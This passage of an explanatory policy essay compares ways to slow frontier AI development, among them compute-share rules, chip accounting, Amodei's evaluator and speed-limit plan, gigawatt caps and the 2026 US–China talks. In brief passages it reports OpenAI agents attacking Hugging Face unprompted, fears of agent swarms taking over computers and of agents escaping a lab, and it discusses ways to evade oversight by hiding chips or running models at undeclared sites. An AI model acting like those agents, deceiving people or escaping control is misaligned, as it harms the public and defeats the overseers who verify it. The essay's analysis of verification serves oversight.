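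A company with one million H100-equivalents might use half of them for research, roughly the share OpenAI used in 2025. The 70% and 25% minimums would cut the computing it may use to improve its models from 500,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000, which could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The authors also assume that published safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing would.

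The company can undo the cut by buying nine million more H100-equivalents, which brings its 5% back to 500,000. That takes a little over three years if its stock doubles every year, and about 20 months at the fourfold yearly growth that Plan A permits. The rule also gives companies a new reason to buy chips, because every 20 they add let them use one more for the work they care about most.

Auditors would also need to know how many chips the company has. If it hid another 50,000, it could double the computing it uses to improve its models while its records for the declared million chips stayed accurate. An error of five percentage points in measuring the customers' share could hide an increase of the same size. Auditors with company laptops and protected whistleblowers might be enough inside one country. Between rival governments, a share rule requires chip accounting first, as does a ban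 on large training runs.

### From American law to an agreement with China

The authors think slowing American companies would be useful even if China did nothing. They estimate that American models are four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms. American law alone could therefore delay AI progress by about a year, while an international agreement could delay it by years or even decades.

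The options for an international agreement are broadly the same, but the extra time changes which are practical. Governments could use some of that time to build the institutions that a risk ceiling needs, which the authors consider the best system if regulators run it competently. They could also demand fuller access for auditors and share more research, because both sides would be giving up secrets.

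A pause looks less attractive between countries, at least at short notice. An American regulator could order a company to do nothing but serve customers, and could send inspectors to check. The United States and China would have no trusted way to check this in each other's data centers unless they had prepared one. The AI Futures Project warns that each country might then have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. A shutdown would be easy to verify, but it would also stop the harmless inference the pause was meant to allow. If governments developed equipment beforehand that limits existing data centers to inference, they would avoid much of this disruption.

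The authors would begin strict limits no later than the point when companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but all favor starting with mild ones so that regulators gain experience. Waiting for the milestone is risky because AI may be well past it by the time people agree that AI has reached it.

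### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published his own plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI progress. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

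He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were not yet good enough at deceiving people or acting on their own for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Researchers can learn more from the models of 2026, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This answers the objection that researchers would have nothing to study during a pause, though it is unlikely to reassure people who wanted to stop before such models existed.

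The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

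Sam Altman of OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but did not think companies had to wait for new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. He also asked the government to help coordinate a slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he suggested Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Altman's position, like OpenAI's 2023 proposal, is much weaker than a ban, but he now accepts that the companies should not go as fast as they can.

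### Levels of agreement

For the third step, Amodei described agreements of increasing difficulty. According to ABC News's summary, the easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder agreement would cover testing new models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. An even harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself.

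A full pause would go further than any of these. Amodei does not want one, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Each kind of agreement would give inspectors different work:

| Agreement | Type of rule | What the other government has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Restriction on deployment | Whether anyone uses AI for the forbidden purpose |
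| Tests before release | Condition for deployment | Whether the tests were honest and covered every model |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Restriction on research | What the newest models are doing inside companies |
| Full pause | Ban on training | Whether any large training run is taking place |

The difficulty is mostly political, since each agreement would require governments to give up more than the one before. But a speed limit may be harder to inspect than a pause, which is why Plan A starts with a halt to new training. A speed limit allows training, inference and some research by AI, so inspectors would have to know what each model was doing. A company could also copy its newest model to an undeclared site and let it do research there. None of these agreements includes a chip cap, but the speed limit and the pause would both need a reliable list of chips.

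### The comparison with missiles

Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which limited how much destruction a war could cause but let each country keep its deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would similarly give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

The comparison with missile caps holds for the general idea that rivals can limit a competition without ending it, but it works less well for how the limit would operate. The Soviet Union could count American silos by satellite, and a thousand missiles were a sufficient deterrent whether the other side had a thousand or eleven hundred. A limit on the speed of AI progress has no such object to count, and governments care about who is ahead in AI.

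Whether a speed limit preserves the American lead depends on whom it binds. Suppose the lead is six months. If both countries go at half speed, China needs 12 months to reach the level of today's American models, so the lead doubles in time. If the limit binds only the most advanced developers and China continues at full speed, China catches up in 12 months. China could reasonably object to the first version and the United States to the second, and a cap on missiles does not pose the same choice.

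Anthropic had itself pointed out that a slowdown would be hard to verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's statement that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic added that inspections and trust took decades to develop in earlier arms control, and that a country which quietly continued while others paused could take the lead. According to Quartz (2026), the company said a slowdown would be credible only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms and could verify that the others had stopped. Amodei's evaluators could do some of this verification within American companies. Verification between the two countries would also require Chinese companies to admit evaluators whom Washington trusted, and American companies to admit evaluators whom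 Beijing trusted.

The closest AI equivalent of a missile cap is a limit on chips, which inspectors can count. Amodei would keep American export controls on advanced chips, so the two countries would not be bound equally. China would accept a common speed limit while the United States continued to restrict Chinese access to those chips.

That combination explains much of the hostile reaction. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the essay "self-serving editorializing" and an attempt to hold on to a vanishing lead, as Forlini reports. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said China did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. Self-interest would not make the essay's argument wrong, and Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before any competitor was required to. But a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask why chips were not part of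 the deal.

### Fourteen days

The November essay names five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. It also describes a speed limit for Anthropic, which will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei proposes that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic also said it would delay the first long phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

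This is the AI Futures Project's age rule with a much shorter wait. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants development to stop, thought the number absurd. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level. The waits would then add at most:

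| Wait after training | Added over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 12 weeks |
| 60 days (proposed law, lower figure) | 12 months |
| 90 days (proposed law, upper figure) | 18 months |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 4.5 years |

The real delay would be shorter than twelve weeks, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. That is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger, although the proposed law could come close to a delay of that length. Anthropic describes its rule as an experiment and a first step, and a company that waited much longer than its competitors would mainly let them take the lead. Still, the rule gives outside evaluators something definite to check, unlike a general promise to be careful.

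### A limit in gigawatts

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposed a much simpler deal. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, published on Continuations, he suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. He expects the next stage of the race, in which AI improves itself, to depend on huge additions of capacity, so he thinks even a "coarse" agreement would bring a significant delay.

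If 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, a gigawatt of data centers can run about a million of them. A site that large would be hard to hide, because satellite images can reveal sites a hundredth of the size, as Koopmanschap and Barten noted. Inspectors could check for such a site without reading code, sorting research into categories or deciding which model was at work, all of which a speed limit of Amodei's kind would require.

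But like a chip cap, the limit also restricts harmless uses. A country could meet growing demand for AI services only by making existing sites more efficient or by taking computing from other work.

A limit on new capacity also does nothing about the chips already running. If self-improvement began in the summer of 2026, as Amodei says, it began on existing hardware, and a company could speed it up by moving chips from customers to research. A share rule would stop that, while a capacity limit would close the share rule's loophole for companies that grow. For the company with one million H100-equivalents, which would like to have ten million, the rules compare as follows:

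| Rules in force | Most it could use to improve its models |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 H100-equivalents |
| 70% and 25% minimums only | 500,000 |
| No new capacity, no rule on use | 1,000,000 |
| Both | 50,000 |

The last figure would not stay at 50,000 for long, because gigawatts measure electricity, not computing. If the company replaced its H100s with chips that did twice as much work per watt, its computing would double without any new construction. A limit in H100-equivalents would avoid this, but satellite images don't show what is inside a data center, so inspectors would have to count the chips on site.

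The choice of unit also affects which country gains. Equal limits in gigawatts would give more computing to the country with the more efficient chips, which would be the United States as long as American export controls kept the best chips from China. China's advantage in building power stations would matter less. China might well agree only if the deal also covered the export controls.

### What the governments agreed

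Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea of a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that whoever won AI would win. The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. Forlini also quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who thought that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of advanced models, but that the two countries did not yet agree on basic questions, such as which models to test and how.

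In the talks that followed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September that the two governments warn each other of AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September and accepted the idea. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further round in November. The White House announced both in nearly the same words, but called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*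 (2026).

A hotline doesn't require inspectors or a count of chips. MIRI's gradual route and Friedman's alternative to Plan A both put such channels near the beginning, so the September agreement could be the start of something larger, or it could go no further. A warning that agents have escaped from a laboratory would help the other country defend itself, but the agreement does not oblige either side to prevent an escape.

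At home, Trump chose voluntary rules, signing an accord with six AI companies at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Amodei notes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump also backed the construction of more data centers (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026), which is the opposite of what Wenger's limit would require.

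Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This relates to the second of Amodei's levels, but exchanging methods would not make tests mandatory. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

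Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled.

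The meeting did produce one understanding about the use of AI. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In principle, this restricts deployment, but an outsider can hardly tell, even by counting chips, whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.
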